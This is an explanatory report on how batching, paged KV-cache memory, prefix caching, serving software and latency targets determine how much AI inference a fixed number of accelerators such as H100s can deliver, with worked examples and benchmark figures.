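# How much more AI inference a fixed stock of accelerators can serve through efficiency

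## What sets the amount of AI work a fixed stock of chips can do

Inference means running a trained AI model to answer requests. Training is the separate, earlier process that produces the model. Both run on accelerators, which are chips used for AI arithmetic. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). People estimating how much AI a company or country can run usually start by counting these chips.

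The number of chips only partly determines how much AI work they can do. An operator can get more work from the same chips by sharing them better, keeping them busier, storing a model's numbers in fewer bits or switching to a smaller model. These gains would matter most if the number of chips stopped growing, whether from a lack of factories or a legal limit. How far output could still rise depends on how a chip's time is divided while it processes a request.

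### How a chip answers a request

A language model processes text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The chip handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the input tokens at once. In decode, it writes the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as often limited by arithmetic and decode as limited by memory.

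The chip stores its intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. This store is the KV cache (K and V stand for "keys" and "values", two sets of numbers that the model uses to relate each token to earlier ones). Every active request has its own cache, which grows with every token. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates the cache size for Llama 2-13B, an older open model with 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). One conversation of 8,192 tokens needs 6.7 GB of cache, compared with 26 GB for the model itself. Later Llama models have a design that makes the cache several times smaller, but it is still too large to ignore.

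A chip usually processes a batch of requests from different users in each step. Larger batches raise throughput, the number of tokens per second the chip produces for all users combined, but lower interactivity, the number of tokens per second each user receives. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark of this trade-off, InferenceX. In one configuration in its *InferenceX Articles* (2026), raising interactivity from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per chip.

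Operators therefore set a latency target: the longest wait, or the lowest interactivity, that they will allow. Some products need a quick first token and others a quick complete answer, while an overnight job needs neither. The target has a large effect on what a chip can produce. SemiAnalysis gives figures for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, on NVIDIA's H100 chip, in its comparisons of that chip with the GB200 and the GB300, two newer products:

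| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per H100 | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 739 | $0.44 |
| 54 | 554 | $0.59 |
| 71 | 281 | $1.16 |
| 77 | 224 | $1.45 |

SemiAnalysis interpolates these values between measured points, so the last digits are not reliable. The chip and the model are the same in every row, but serving each user at 45 tokens per second instead of 77 more than triples the output per chip. A figure for tokens per chip therefore means little without the speed each user gets.

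### The capacity identity

The work that a stock of chips delivers is a product of a few factors:

tasks per second = chips × share assigned to serving × utilization × throughput per busy chip ÷ tokens per task

This identity is true by definition, just as distance is speed multiplied by time. Matching every claimed gain to a term in it makes double counting easier to spot, but the identity can't be used to predict anything.

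The share of chips assigned to serving is whatever remains after training, research and testing. An operator can choose to raise it, but this slows progress on the next model.

Utilization is the share of available chip time spent serving requests. It never reaches 100% in a live service because traffic varies over the day and machines break. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that idle machines kept ready for traffic spikes and failures accounted for 10% of the energy used for a median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant. Idle machines probably made up a larger share of machine time, because they draw less power than busy ones.

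Throughput per busy chip depends on the model, the number format, the serving software and the latency target. It also reflects the share of its peak arithmetic that the chip achieves while busy. Engineers often call this share "utilization", but it must be kept separate from the share of time the chip is busy, which has the same name, because a chip can work on requests every second of the day and still use less than 1% of its peak arithmetic.

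The number of tokens per task varies more than any other factor. Reasoning models write out long reasoning before the answer that the user sees. Coding agents call a model repeatedly while they edit files and run programs, and they send it very long inputs. In the recorded sessions that SemiAnalysis replays for its agent benchmark, the median input is 140,000 tokens. Most of the input repeats earlier turns, and a perfect cache would cover 99.2% of it in the median case.

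So tokens differ in how much chip time they take, and the identity uses averages over a mix of tokens. In *SLIM*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2026) timed Mistral-7B, a small open model, on H100 chips. Longer inputs added less than two seconds to the total time, whereas lengthening the output to 2,048 tokens raised it to 26 seconds. If users move towards long outputs, throughput per chip falls even on the same chips.

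A hypothetical operator has 10,000 chips and assigns 60% of them to serving. Those chips are busy half the time, each produces 500 tokens per second when busy, and an average task uses 2,000 tokens, so the operator completes 750 tasks per second. Raising utilization from 50% to 75% increases throughput to 1,125 tasks per second. If the average task then grows to 10,000 tokens, throughput falls to 225 tasks per second, which is below the original 750 despite the higher utilization.

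The factors also affect one another. An operator that packs the same requests into larger batches on fewer chips raises the throughput of the busy chips but leaves the others idle. Total output doesn't rise until new requests arrive to use the idle chips.

### Memory-bound and compute-bound work

To produce a token, a chip has to move the model's parameters from its memory to its arithmetic units and then calculate with them. These steps overlap, so the slower one determines how long the token takes. Work is memory-bound when the chip spends longer moving data than calculating, and compute-bound when calculating takes longer.

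A dense model with 70 billion parameters uses all of them for every token. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, it occupies 70 GB. An H100 running this model can move 3.35 terabytes of data per second to and from memory and perform about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

With one user, the chip must read all 70 GB for each token. That takes 70 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s, or about 21 milliseconds, which allows at most 48 tokens per second. Each token also requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 140 billion operations in all, which the chip can do in 0.07 milliseconds. Its arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

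When the chip serves a batch of users, it still reads the parameters once per step but applies them to one token for each user. Reading takes 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds per user. The two times are equal at about 295 users. Up to that point, adding a user barely slows the others, and the chip's maximum total output rises from 48 to about 14,100 tokens per second. Beyond it, each additional user slows the others down.

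The threshold doesn't depend on the model's size. At one byte per parameter, it equals the chip's operations per second divided by twice its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. *How fast can an LLM go?* separately calculates the same threshold of 295 tokens. For the TPU v5e, an older Google chip, *How To Scale Your Model* derives a threshold of 240 tokens at 16 bits, or 120 with 8-bit parameters and 16-bit arithmetic. Prefill easily crosses the threshold because a prompt of several hundred tokens is a batch by itself.

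NVIDIA's product page for the H100 lists 80 GB of memory, 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's data sheet, such operation rates assume sparsity and are half as high without it. Sparsity here is a feature that doubles the speed when a fixed pattern of the model's parameters is zero, which is not the case in an ordinary dense model. The dense rate is therefore 1,979 trillion, the same number that SemiAnalysis' *B200 vs H100* lists. NVIDIA (2022) gave both rates when it announced the chip, as a preliminary 2,000 trillion without sparsity and 4,000 trillion with it. Using the sparse rate for a dense model puts the threshold near 590 users, twice the correct value.

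Both results of the worked case are ceilings, and the one for a single user is more realistic. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* gives a similar figure, 24 milliseconds or 42 tokens per second, for reading the H100's entire 80 GB. It also counts network time and fixed delays, such as the time it takes to launch each small program on the chip. These delays are minor compared with a step of 21 milliseconds, but they account for most of the time at very high speeds. SemiAnalysis calculates that memory bandwidth would allow about 3,050 tokens per second for one user of GLM-5, a large Chinese model, on eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips. The best result it had recorded with conventional software was 256, and specialised software reached 494.

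The 295 users are a good deal further from practice. Memory capacity gets in the way first, since a 70 GB model leaves only 10 GB of an H100 free for everyone's caches. Even with unlimited capacity, though, the chip would have to read each user's KV cache at every step, and no other user can share that reading. How To Scale Your Model puts the whole thing in one formula:

step time = users × cache size ÷ bandwidth + the larger of (2 × users × parameters ÷ operations per second) and (model size ÷ bandwidth)

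Suppose each user's cache holds 1 GB. With 295 users, the chip reads 295 GB of cache per step on top of the model, and the step grows from 21 to 109 milliseconds. Each user gets 9 tokens per second, and the chip produces about 2,700 per second in total, a fifth of the 14,100 that the simpler calculation gave.

Recasens and colleagues observed this on real hardware. While Mistral-7B was decoding under heavy load, memory reads used close to 80% of the bandwidth on average, with peaks near 100%, and the chip's matrix units were active less than 30% of the time. The cause was attention, the part of the model that reads the cache, which performed about four operations per byte whatever the load, so larger batches never made it compute-bound. Their H100s had slower memory than the standard version (1.62 TB/s), which brings the limit on sooner, but the mechanism does not depend on that. *AI Hardware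 Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also concludes that sustained bandwidth rather than peak arithmetic governs token rates in interactive serving.

### Four meanings of "efficiency"

"Efficiency" can mean more tokens per chip, per dollar or per watt, or more finished tasks per chip. These measures can change by different amounts, and sometimes in opposite directions.

The gain from a newer generation of chips depends on whether it is measured per chip, per watt or per dollar. According to specifications listed by SemiAnalysis, a B200 has 2.27 times the 8-bit arithmetic throughput of an H100 and 2.39 times the memory bandwidth. It draws 1.43 times the power and costs 1.34 times as much to rent by the hour. On paper, that makes it about 2.3 times better per chip, 1.6 to 1.7 times better per watt and 1.7 to 1.8 times better per dollar. An operator that owns H100s and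 cannot buy other chips gets none of these gains.

Cost figures are the easiest to misread. NVIDIA advertises the B200 as roughly 4.5 times cheaper per token than the H100 on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at $0.02 against $0.09 per million tokens. But the B200 figure is for 55 tokens per second for each user and the H100 figure is for 66, and the two chips ran different serving software. Some of the B200's advantage therefore comes from serving each user more slowly, and some may come from software that might also have helped the H100. A fall in chip rental prices would also lower the cost per token, but it wouldn't increase the number of tokens a chip can produce.

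Tokens per watt matters where electricity is scarcer than chips, and Ma and Patterson point out that power often constrains data centres. But an operator who lowers the H100's adjustable power limit may get more tokens per watt and fewer per chip. If the number of chips is fixed and power is plentiful, that tradeoff reduces the total number of tokens the operator can serve.

The capacity identity calculates finished tasks per chip, the measure closest to what users want. Producing more tokens per chip does not guarantee more finished tasks. Suppose a smaller model doubles the tokens per chip but completes 60% of the tasks it attempts, while the larger one completes 90%. If both use the same number of tokens per attempt, finished tasks per chip rise by a third.

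Public data on this measure are rare. Elsworth and colleagues come close, reporting that the energy for a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. They attribute a factor of 23 to changes in the models and 1.4 to better utilization. Emissions in a category that includes hardware manufacturing fell 36-fold per prompt, which they attribute to fewer machine-hours per prompt. That is nearly the same as more prompts per machine, but it is not a same-chip gain, meaning a rise in output on unchanged hardware with the same model and latency target. Google changed its models during the year, the paper lists newer TPUs among the causes, and the median prompt of 2025 may not necessarily require the same work as that of 2024.

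### A frozen stock and a capped count

"A fixed number of chips" can mean either a frozen stock or a capped count. In a frozen stock, the chips stay the same, so output can rise only through better use of them. Under a capped count, the number stays fixed, but the owner may replace old chips with better ones.

On DeepSeek R1, at 54 tokens per second for each user, SemiAnalysis reports 554 tokens per second from an H100 and 6,310 from each chip of a GB200 NVL72, a newer NVIDIA system that links 72 chips. That is a factor of 11, and it rises to 25 at 77 tokens per second for each user. Both far exceed the ratio of about 2.3 between the specifications of the H100 and the B200, which is closely related to the GB200. The link between the 72 chips probably accounts for part of the difference, and 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks, may account for more. The saving in money is smaller, about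 sevenfold at the lower speed, because an hour on a GB200 chip costs $1.86, against $1.17 for an H100, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*.

An owner who replaced every H100 this way could run many times as much inference on that model with the same number of chips, which would weaken a legal cap on chip count. If the law capped total arithmetic instead, replacement would add much less, although decode would still gain from new chips with more memory bandwidth per unit of arithmetic.

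### Slack

Slack is the highest useful output that a fixed stock of chips could reach through efficiency, divided by its current useful output. An operator with a slack of 3 could do three times its current work on the chips it already has.

Its size depends on the starting point. Return to the 70-billion-parameter model on one H100, with 1 GB of cache per user and memory capacity left aside, and suppose that the operator promises each user at least 25 tokens per second. The formula for the step time then allows 64 users at once. Counting only the gain from larger batches, three operators with identical chips have very different amounts of slack:

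| Users in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second from the chip | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 47 | 34 |
| 16 | 39 | 623 | 2.6 |
| 64 | 25 | 1,600 | 1 |

An engineer who moved from the first row to the last could truthfully report a 34-fold gain on the same hardware, but an operator already in the last row would gain nothing from that change. That operator could still raise output by giving users a slower service than it now promises.

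The slack of a country or an industry lies between the lowest and highest slack among its operators. Suppose two operators have equal numbers of identical chips, and the first runs at 90% of its attainable output and the second at 30%. Their slacks are 1.1 and 3.3. Together they could produce 1.7 times what they produce now, and nearly all of the increase would have to come from the second operator.

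Slack also shrinks as operators use it. If a stock starts with a slack of 6 and its operator achieves a threefold gain, a factor of 2 is left. A new technique can raise the ceiling and restore some slack, so any estimate of slack holds only for its date and the methods known then.

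## Batching: serving many requests with each pass through the model

A chip that decodes for one user spends nearly all its time reading the model's parameters from memory. Batching uses each read to serve many users.

### How one read serves many users

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. To produce a token, the chip turns the user's latest token into a list of a few thousand numbers and multiplies the list by one matrix after another. A matrix is too large for the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units, so the chip fetches it from main memory piece by piece. With one user, the chip multiplies each piece by one list, discards the piece and fetches the next. With 30 users, it multiplies each piece by 30 lists before discarding it, so it still fetches each piece only once.

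Each pass generates one new token for every user in the batch. The users share only the reading of the weights, so their separate KV caches eventually limit the batch size.

Batching doesn't appear to make answers worse. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested several batch sizes on reasoning models and found no effect on accuracy.

### Static and continuous batching

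The simplest method is static batching, in which the server collects a group of requests, runs them together until the longest one finishes and then starts the next group. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes two problems with it. Requests arrive at different times, so early ones wait for the group to fill and late ones wait for the current group to finish. Requests also differ in length, and simple software pads the short ones to match the long ones, which wastes arithmetic and memory.

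Suppose a batch contains four requests that need 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens of output. The batch runs for 1,000 steps, until the longest request finishes. It could produce 4,000 tokens in that time, but the requests need only 1,600, so 60% of the capacity is unused.

Continuous batching removes most of this waste. Orca, a serving system from 2022, takes finished requests out of the batch after every step and adds waiting ones. In the example, a fifth request takes the first one's place after 100 steps. If there is memory for it, a new request waits for one step, typically tens of milliseconds.

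Batching needs a steady supply of requests. Li and colleagues sent reasoning problems to modern engines in rounds, starting each round only after the previous one finished. A few hard problems ran long after the rest, with no new requests to fill the empty places, and the share of cache memory in use swung between 3% and 70%. A service with thousands of independent customers rarely has this problem, but a company that runs its own jobs in rounds can lose much of the benefit.

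### Paged memory for the KV cache

Continuous batching keeps a batch full, but memory determines how many requests the batch can hold. Nobody knows in advance how long an answer, and therefore its cache, will be, so earlier systems reserved one unbroken stretch of memory per request, long enough for the longest possible text, such as 2,048 tokens. A request that stopped after 100 tokens had kept other requests from using the space for the remaining 1,948. In the systems that Kwon and colleagues measured, only 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory held actual tokens.

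Their solution, PagedAttention, copies the way operating systems manage a computer's memory. Their serving engine, vLLM, divides the cache memory into blocks of 16 tokens and keeps a table of where each request's blocks are. It gives a request a new block only when the last one is full, so each request wastes at most 15 tokens of space. Several answers to the same prompt can also share the prompt's blocks. If the blocks run out, vLLM pauses some requests and either copies their caches to the server's ordinary memory or deletes them and recomputes them later.

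Looking up the table made the attention calculation 20–26% slower, but the larger batches more than made up for it. On A100 chips, the generation before the H100, Kwon and colleagues replayed requests with the lengths of real ChatGPT conversations and compared the request rates that each system could sustain at similar latency:

| Compared with | vLLM's request rate |
|---|---|
| Orca, if it knew every answer's length in advance | 1.7 to 2.7 times higher |
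| Orca, reserving the maximum length | 2.7 to 8 times higher |
| FasterTransformer, with static batches | up to 22 times higher |

Orca's code was not public, so the comparison used versions that Kwon and colleagues wrote themselves. FasterTransformer wasted memory much as the maximum-length Orca did. The ratio of 22 to 8 therefore suggests that continuous batching alone accounted for a factor of two or three, although the two maximum figures may come from different models.

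Paging helped less where memory was plentiful. A 175-billion-parameter model on eight chips left 264 GB for caches, so when requests were short, the older systems could also run large batches, and computing speed became the limit on throughput.

The industry already has these gains. The survey *LLM Inference Serving* (2024) called PagedAttention an industry norm and listed vLLM, TGI and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM among the engines that supported it. An operator that uses any of these engines has had the gains for years.

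### How many users fit in memory

The 70 GB model from the previous section leaves about 10 GB of an 80 GB chip for caches, if the engine needs no other working memory. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gives the usual formula for the size of a cache:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the keys and the values. Suppose the model has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, and stores each number in one byte. Each token then takes 163,840 bytes, or about 0.16 MB. The model has so few key-value heads because it uses grouped-query attention, in which several parts of the attention calculation share one set of keys and values. Older models lack it. OPT-13B, which Kwon and colleagues used, needs 0.8 MB per token at 16 bits, five times as much, even though it is less than a fifth of the size.

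The caches of about 30 users, at 2,000 tokens each, fit into the 10 GB. Every step now reads 70 GB of weights and almost 10 GB of caches, which takes 24 milliseconds. The chip produces about 1,250 tokens per second, 26 times the maximum of 48 for a single user. Each user gets about 42 tokens per second, an eighth less than that maximum.

Longer texts quickly reduce this advantage:

| Tokens held for each user | Users that fit | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second from the chip |
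|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 122 | 42 | 5,100 |
| 2,000 | 30 | 42 | 1,250 |
| 8,000 | 7 | 42 | 300 |
| 32,000 | 1 | 45 | 45 |

Output falls by a factor of more than 100 from the first row to the last, with the same chip, model and software. A coding agent's request with the median input of 140,000 tokens would need 23 GB and not fit.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much paging helps. Without paging, if only 20.4% to 38.2% of the 10 GB held real tokens, 6 to 11 users would fit instead of 30, and the chip would produce about 280 to 500 tokens per second. Paging would therefore raise output by a factor of 2.5 to 4.5, close to the two- to fourfold gain that Kwon and colleagues report overall.

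Verma read the cache size from vLLM, an inference engine, while it was running Qwen3-14B, a Chinese open model, on one H100. The cache had room for 245,088 tokens, enough for 119 users at 2,048 tokens each or 7 at 32,768. These user counts come from dividing the cache size by the tokens per user; Verma did not load the chip until it ran out of memory. Real batches are likely to be somewhat smaller, because an operator needs to reserve space for answers that are still growing.

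An operator can make room for more users by spreading the model over several chips. Two H100s have 160 GB of memory in total, and one copy of the model takes 70 GB. The remaining 90 GB holds 274 users, or 137 per chip instead of 30. If communication between the chips took no time, each chip would produce about 5,700 tokens per second instead of 1,250. The real gain is smaller because communication does take time, but it explains why operators seldom run a model on the fewest chips that can hold it. Quantization also makes room for more users by shrinking the weights.

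### From one request to a full batch on one H100

Verma also measured how much batching can change the output of a single chip. He or she ran Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, on one H100 to answer school mathematics problems, with at most 256 tokens per answer. In the first comparison, the widely used Hugging Face software library produced 24.1 tokens per second when it handled one request at a time and 653.5 in fixed batches of 32. vLLM, which managed the batch itself, produced 13,392.5, or 556 times the rate for one request at a time.

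Only part of this ratio comes from batching, since vLLM also does the same calculations with faster software. In a second set of runs, Verma used vLLM throughout and changed only the batching. Together, the two sets allow a rough separation:

| Requests in the batch | Hugging Face, tokens per second | vLLM, tokens per second | vLLM, latency in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.1 | 139.6 | 1.83 |
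| 8 | | 947 | 1.92 |
| 32 | 653.5 | 3,377 | 2.13 |
| 128 | | 10,230 | 2.82 |
| Continuous batching | | 17,686 | 6.54 |

vLLM was 5.8 times faster than the Hugging Face library when processing one request at a time and 5.2 times faster with batches of 32. Batching accounts for the rest of the 556-fold difference, a factor of roughly 100. Within vLLM alone, switching from single requests to continuous batching raised output 127-fold.

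Slack is measured from what operators do now, so neither number measures it. No large operator runs its ordinary service one request at a time. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek all use more elaborate batching than this experiment does. An operator with any standard engine and enough traffic is already near the bottom of the table. The 556-fold gain is available to someone who runs a model with a simple script, and such users probably own a very small share of the world's accelerators.

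Some premium services do not batch requests. SemiAnalysis' *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) describes TileRT, decoding software that handles one request at a time on an eight-chip server. The Chinese companies Xiaomi and Z.ai use it for their premium services. Both chose to give up output for speed, and could recover that output by ending the services.

### The price in waiting time

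At first, batching adds little latency. In Verma's runs, going from one request to 128 raised output 73-fold and added one second of latency. Switching from the fixed batch of 128 to continuous batching then multiplied output by 1.7 but latency by 2.3. All the requests were available at the start, so these latencies don't represent a live service, where requests arrive over time.

Verma tested random arrivals separately, with a newer version of vLLM and a different workload. As the load rose from 4 to 64 requests per second, the median wait for the first token grew from 67 to 84 milliseconds, and the 99th-percentile wait from 80 to 124 milliseconds. Each test had only 200 requests, so the 99th-percentile figures depend on the two or three slowest requests in each test.

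The tradeoff between output speed and throughput becomes much steeper when users want very fast output. In the August 2026 SemiAnalysis configuration from the previous section, a tenfold increase in interactivity (output speed per user) cut throughput per chip about 30-fold.

Speed matters more to users of reasoning models, because the model writes many tokens before the user sees anything. Li and colleagues found that larger batches raised throughput but delayed the first visible token. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, the user waits 200 seconds at 25 tokens per second and 19 seconds at 260. The slower speed would be much easier to accept in an ordinary chat, where the answer appears as the model writes it.

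### Slower service as a reserve of capacity

An operator that runs short of chips can instead use larger batches and accept slower answers. Patel and colleagues estimate that a million output tokens from DeepSeek R1 on NVIDIA's B200 chip cost about $0.56 at 50 tokens per second for each user and about $4 at 125. An hour on the chip costs the same in both cases, so the slower service must produce about seven times as many tokens per chip.

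Most providers of open models have probably used up much of this reserve. Patel and colleagues found that a typical provider on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, was already serving DeepSeek R1 at about 35 tokens per second. Slowing down also helps only while there is memory for more caches. In the one-chip example above, 30 users at 42 tokens per second each fill the memory, so the operator could not add another user even by cutting the speed to 20. Bulk jobs that can wait for hours offer a different reserve, because operators can run them during quiet periods in the day.

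Slower answers can also waste chips elsewhere. Patel and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs its tests on a $3.3 million rack of 72 accelerators. If the agent takes 2.5 times as long, the same amount of testing needs 2.5 times as many racks.

### Fast modes

Some companies now sell speed as a separate product. Anthropic introduced a "fast mode" for its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Willison (2026), it was 2.5 times faster and cost six times the normal price, at $150 per million output tokens instead of $25.

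Patel and colleagues argue that such a service needs only smaller batches on the same chips. Their B200 figures fit this well, with a 2.5-fold increase in speed raising the cost sevenfold. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation states that the service runs the same model in "a faster inference configuration" and does not shorten the wait for the first token. This is what one would expect if Anthropic shrank only the decode batches, but the company has not confirmed that it does. The software engineer Goedecke points out that AI companies don't publish how their fast modes work, and believes that OpenAI's runs on special chips made by Cerebras.

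If the explanation is right, fast modes leave a fixed stock of chips with less capacity for other users. If a fast token takes seven times as much chip time as a standard one, and a tenth of all tokens are fast, the chips produce 37% fewer tokens than they would with only standard service. Ending the fast mode would then raise output by 60%.

The sevenfold ratio is probably too high for Anthropic's current models. Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for its coding tool lists $40 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5, which the unofficial guide claudefa.st puts at twice the standard price. If a fast token took seven times the chip time of a standard one, it would earn Anthropic less than a third as much per chip-hour, and a company short of chips would have little reason to sell it. Anthropic may have found ways to serve small batches with less chip time, or the original price may have been high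 mainly to limit demand. If the true ratio is closer to two, ending the fast mode in the example would raise output by only 10%.

Operators can draw on this reserve quickly. Anthropic sets separate limits for fast and standard requests, and its coding tool switches users to standard speed when they reach the fast limit. SemiAnalysis notes that a provider can use software to move GPUs between fast and standard service hour by hour. A provider short of chips could therefore shrink its fast service within a day, but it would give up the customers who pay the most per token.

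## Serving software: how much faster the same chips become over time

Serving software forms batches and determines how often a chip repeats work, how a model is split across several chips, and how long each chip waits between calculations. Engineers keep improving this software after a chip goes on sale, so the same chip can produce more tokens in its second year than in its first.

Published gains on unchanged hardware range from 9% in seven months to 110-fold in 26 days. Much of this spread comes from how poor the software was at the start.

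### Reusing the cache for repeated input

When a user continues a conversation, the application usually resends the whole earlier conversation to the model. Without prefix caching, the server repeats the prefill for all of it. A serving engine that uses prefix caching keeps the KV cache after it answers, finds the longest stored text that matches the beginning of the new request, and runs prefill only on the rest. The match has to begin at the first token, because each token's cache entries depend on the tokens before it. Changing a date at the top of a prompt can therefore prevent the engine from reusing the cache for everything after the date.

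Coding agents gain the most. With the median input of 140,000 tokens and the 99.2% reuse that a perfect cache would allow, only about 1,100 tokens are new. Suppose eight H100s together run the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples. They have room for 24 such requests and can decode about 130 tokens per second per chip. Counting only the main matrix arithmetic, one request with a 500-token answer takes this much chip time:

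| | Prefill, chip-seconds | Decode, chip-seconds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 9.9 | 3.9 | 13.8 |
| Perfect reuse | 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Reuse raises output about 3.5-fold in this case. If the answer were 5,000 tokens long, decode would take ten times as long and the gain would shrink to 25%. A question with no earlier conversation gains nothing unless it begins with the same instructions as other requests.

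The operator has to store the caches, and each of these takes up 23 GB. According to SemiAnalysis, caches fill the chip's own memory first, then the server's ordinary memory, and finally disk. Copying one back at 50 GB per second would take about half a second, compared with 9.9 chip-seconds for a new prefill. The request also has to reach a machine that can access the right cache, so large services either share one pool of caches between machines or consider where the cache is stored when choosing a machine.

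Some newer models make reuse harder. Most layers of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, keep a fixed-size state instead of a growing cache. This saves memory, but an engine could resume from any point only if it saved a separate state for every token. According to SemiAnalysis, vLLM saves one only every 32,000 tokens and at the ends of prompts. If a request diverges from the stored text between two saved states, the engine must repeat some of the prefill.

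### Separate chips for prefill and decode

On a shared chip, each new prompt interrupts users who are already receiving answers. Processing an 8,000-token prompt with the 70-billion-parameter model takes one H100 at least 0.57 seconds, about as long as 24 decode steps. The engine can split the prompt into pieces and mix them with decoding, but this slows every step. An operator with a strict latency target must therefore run smaller batches, which wastes capacity.

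Disaggregated serving runs the two phases on different chips. One group runs prefill and sends the finished caches over the network to another group, which decodes. Each group can then use the batch size and the way of splitting the model that suit its phase. NVIDIA recommends this particularly for long inputs. Disaggregation helps much less when a job has no latency target, because it doesn't matter if a new prompt interrupts the job.

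The network has to carry the caches as fast as the prefill chips produce them. SemiAnalysis divides the size of a cache by its prefill time to get the minimum bandwidth. In the coding example without reuse, that is 23 GB in 9.9 seconds, or about 2.3 GB per second for each prefill chip.

NVIDIA reported nearly 1.5 times the throughput per chip from separating prefill and decode on Llama 3.1 405B, a large dense model from Meta, under a fairly strict latency target. However, the entry with separation ran on a GB200 rack of 72 linked chips, while the one without it ran on a server with eight B200s. The rack's better links probably account for some of the difference, so the gain from separation on the same chips is likely to be smaller.

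### Spreading a mixture-of-experts model over many chips

In a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek R1, each layer has many blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. This saves arithmetic but makes batching less effective, because different users' tokens in a batch need different experts.

Suppose a layer has 256 experts, each token uses eight of them, and eight chips serve 64 users. Each expert then receives two tokens per step on average, so the chips read many parameters for little computation. If the operator spreads the model over 64 chips and serves 512 users, each chip still has eight users, but it holds four experts per layer instead of 32, and each expert receives 16 tokens on average. Each chip reads an eighth as many expert parameters per step and has more memory free for caches. Engineers call this wide expert parallelism. NVIDIA uses it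 where users want fast output, because batches are then small and reading the experts limits speed.

Wide expert parallelism needs fast links between chips because every token's data has to travel to its experts and back in each layer. On Kimi K2.5, an earlier Kimi model, SemiAnalysis recorded a peak of 12,587 tokens per second per chip on a GB200 rack using this method, compared with 4,021 on eight-chip B200 servers. Rack owners can get much of this gain by changing their software, but owners of eight-chip servers, which H100s usually come in, would have to send the data over a slower network.

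Spreading a model across chips also wastes time, because the chips exchange results in every layer and all of them wait for the slowest. If one chip receives a long prompt, it holds up the others. NVIDIA's engineers reduced these waits on DeepSeek R1 by distributing the prompts more evenly.

### Kernels and the gaps between them

A kernel is a small program that runs on the chip, and an ordinary serving engine launches thousands of them one after another. Each kernel writes its results to the chip's main memory, and the next one reads them back. Engineers can fuse several kernels into one, which keeps intermediate results next to the arithmetic units. This removes memory traffic and some of the pauses between kernels.

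Suppose a step launches 2,000 kernels with a gap of two microseconds after each, so the gaps total four milliseconds. If the useful work takes 24 milliseconds, removing every gap raises output by 17%. If the useful work takes five milliseconds, as it might in a fast service with small batches, output rises by 80%.

CUDA Graphs, a feature of NVIDIA's software, records a sequence of kernels and replays it with a single command from the server's processor. This removes most of the work of launching kernels but leaves short pauses between them. TileRT, the engine that serves one request at a time, compiles the whole decoding process into one kernel. On GLM-5, it reached 340 tokens per second for its single user but only 160 tokens per second per chip. A conventional engine on GB300 chips gave each user 154 tokens per second and produced about 240 per chip. TileRT also supports very few models,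 and its engineers have to redo much of their work whenever a model's design changes.

### Results from MLPerf

The best-known record of such gains comes from MLPerf Inference, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons runs twice a year. It is designed to compare whole systems reproducibly (MLCommons, 2026). In the server scenario, requests arrive over time and the system must meet a latency target. For DeepSeek R1, the first token must arrive within two seconds, and each user must then receive at least 12.5 tokens per second in 99% of cases. In the offline scenario, the system processes a large set of requests with no latency target.

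NVIDIA compared two rounds on the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips that was new in the first of them:

| Model and scenario | Tokens per second per chip, September 2025 | Tokens per second per chip, April 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77 |
| DeepSeek R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21 |

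These are strictly same-chip gains, but the server gain on DeepSeek R1 combines two changes. The offline rate, measured without a latency target, rose by a factor of 1.68. Meeting the latency target reduced output by half in September 2025, but by only 18% in April 2026. Eliminating the remaining reduction would raise server output by only another 22%, and by only 5% for Llama 3.1 405B. Any larger gain has to come from raising the offline rate, which rose more slowly than the server rate.

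NVIDIA credits the improvement on DeepSeek R1 to faster and fewer kernels and to better balancing of prompts between chips. NAND Research's *MLPerf Inference 6.0* also credits separate prefill and decode, wide expert parallelism and multi-token prediction (drafting several tokens at once), but NVIDIA links those methods to a new, faster scenario. A change of number format is also unlikely to explain the improvement, because the September entries already stored most parameters in four bits.

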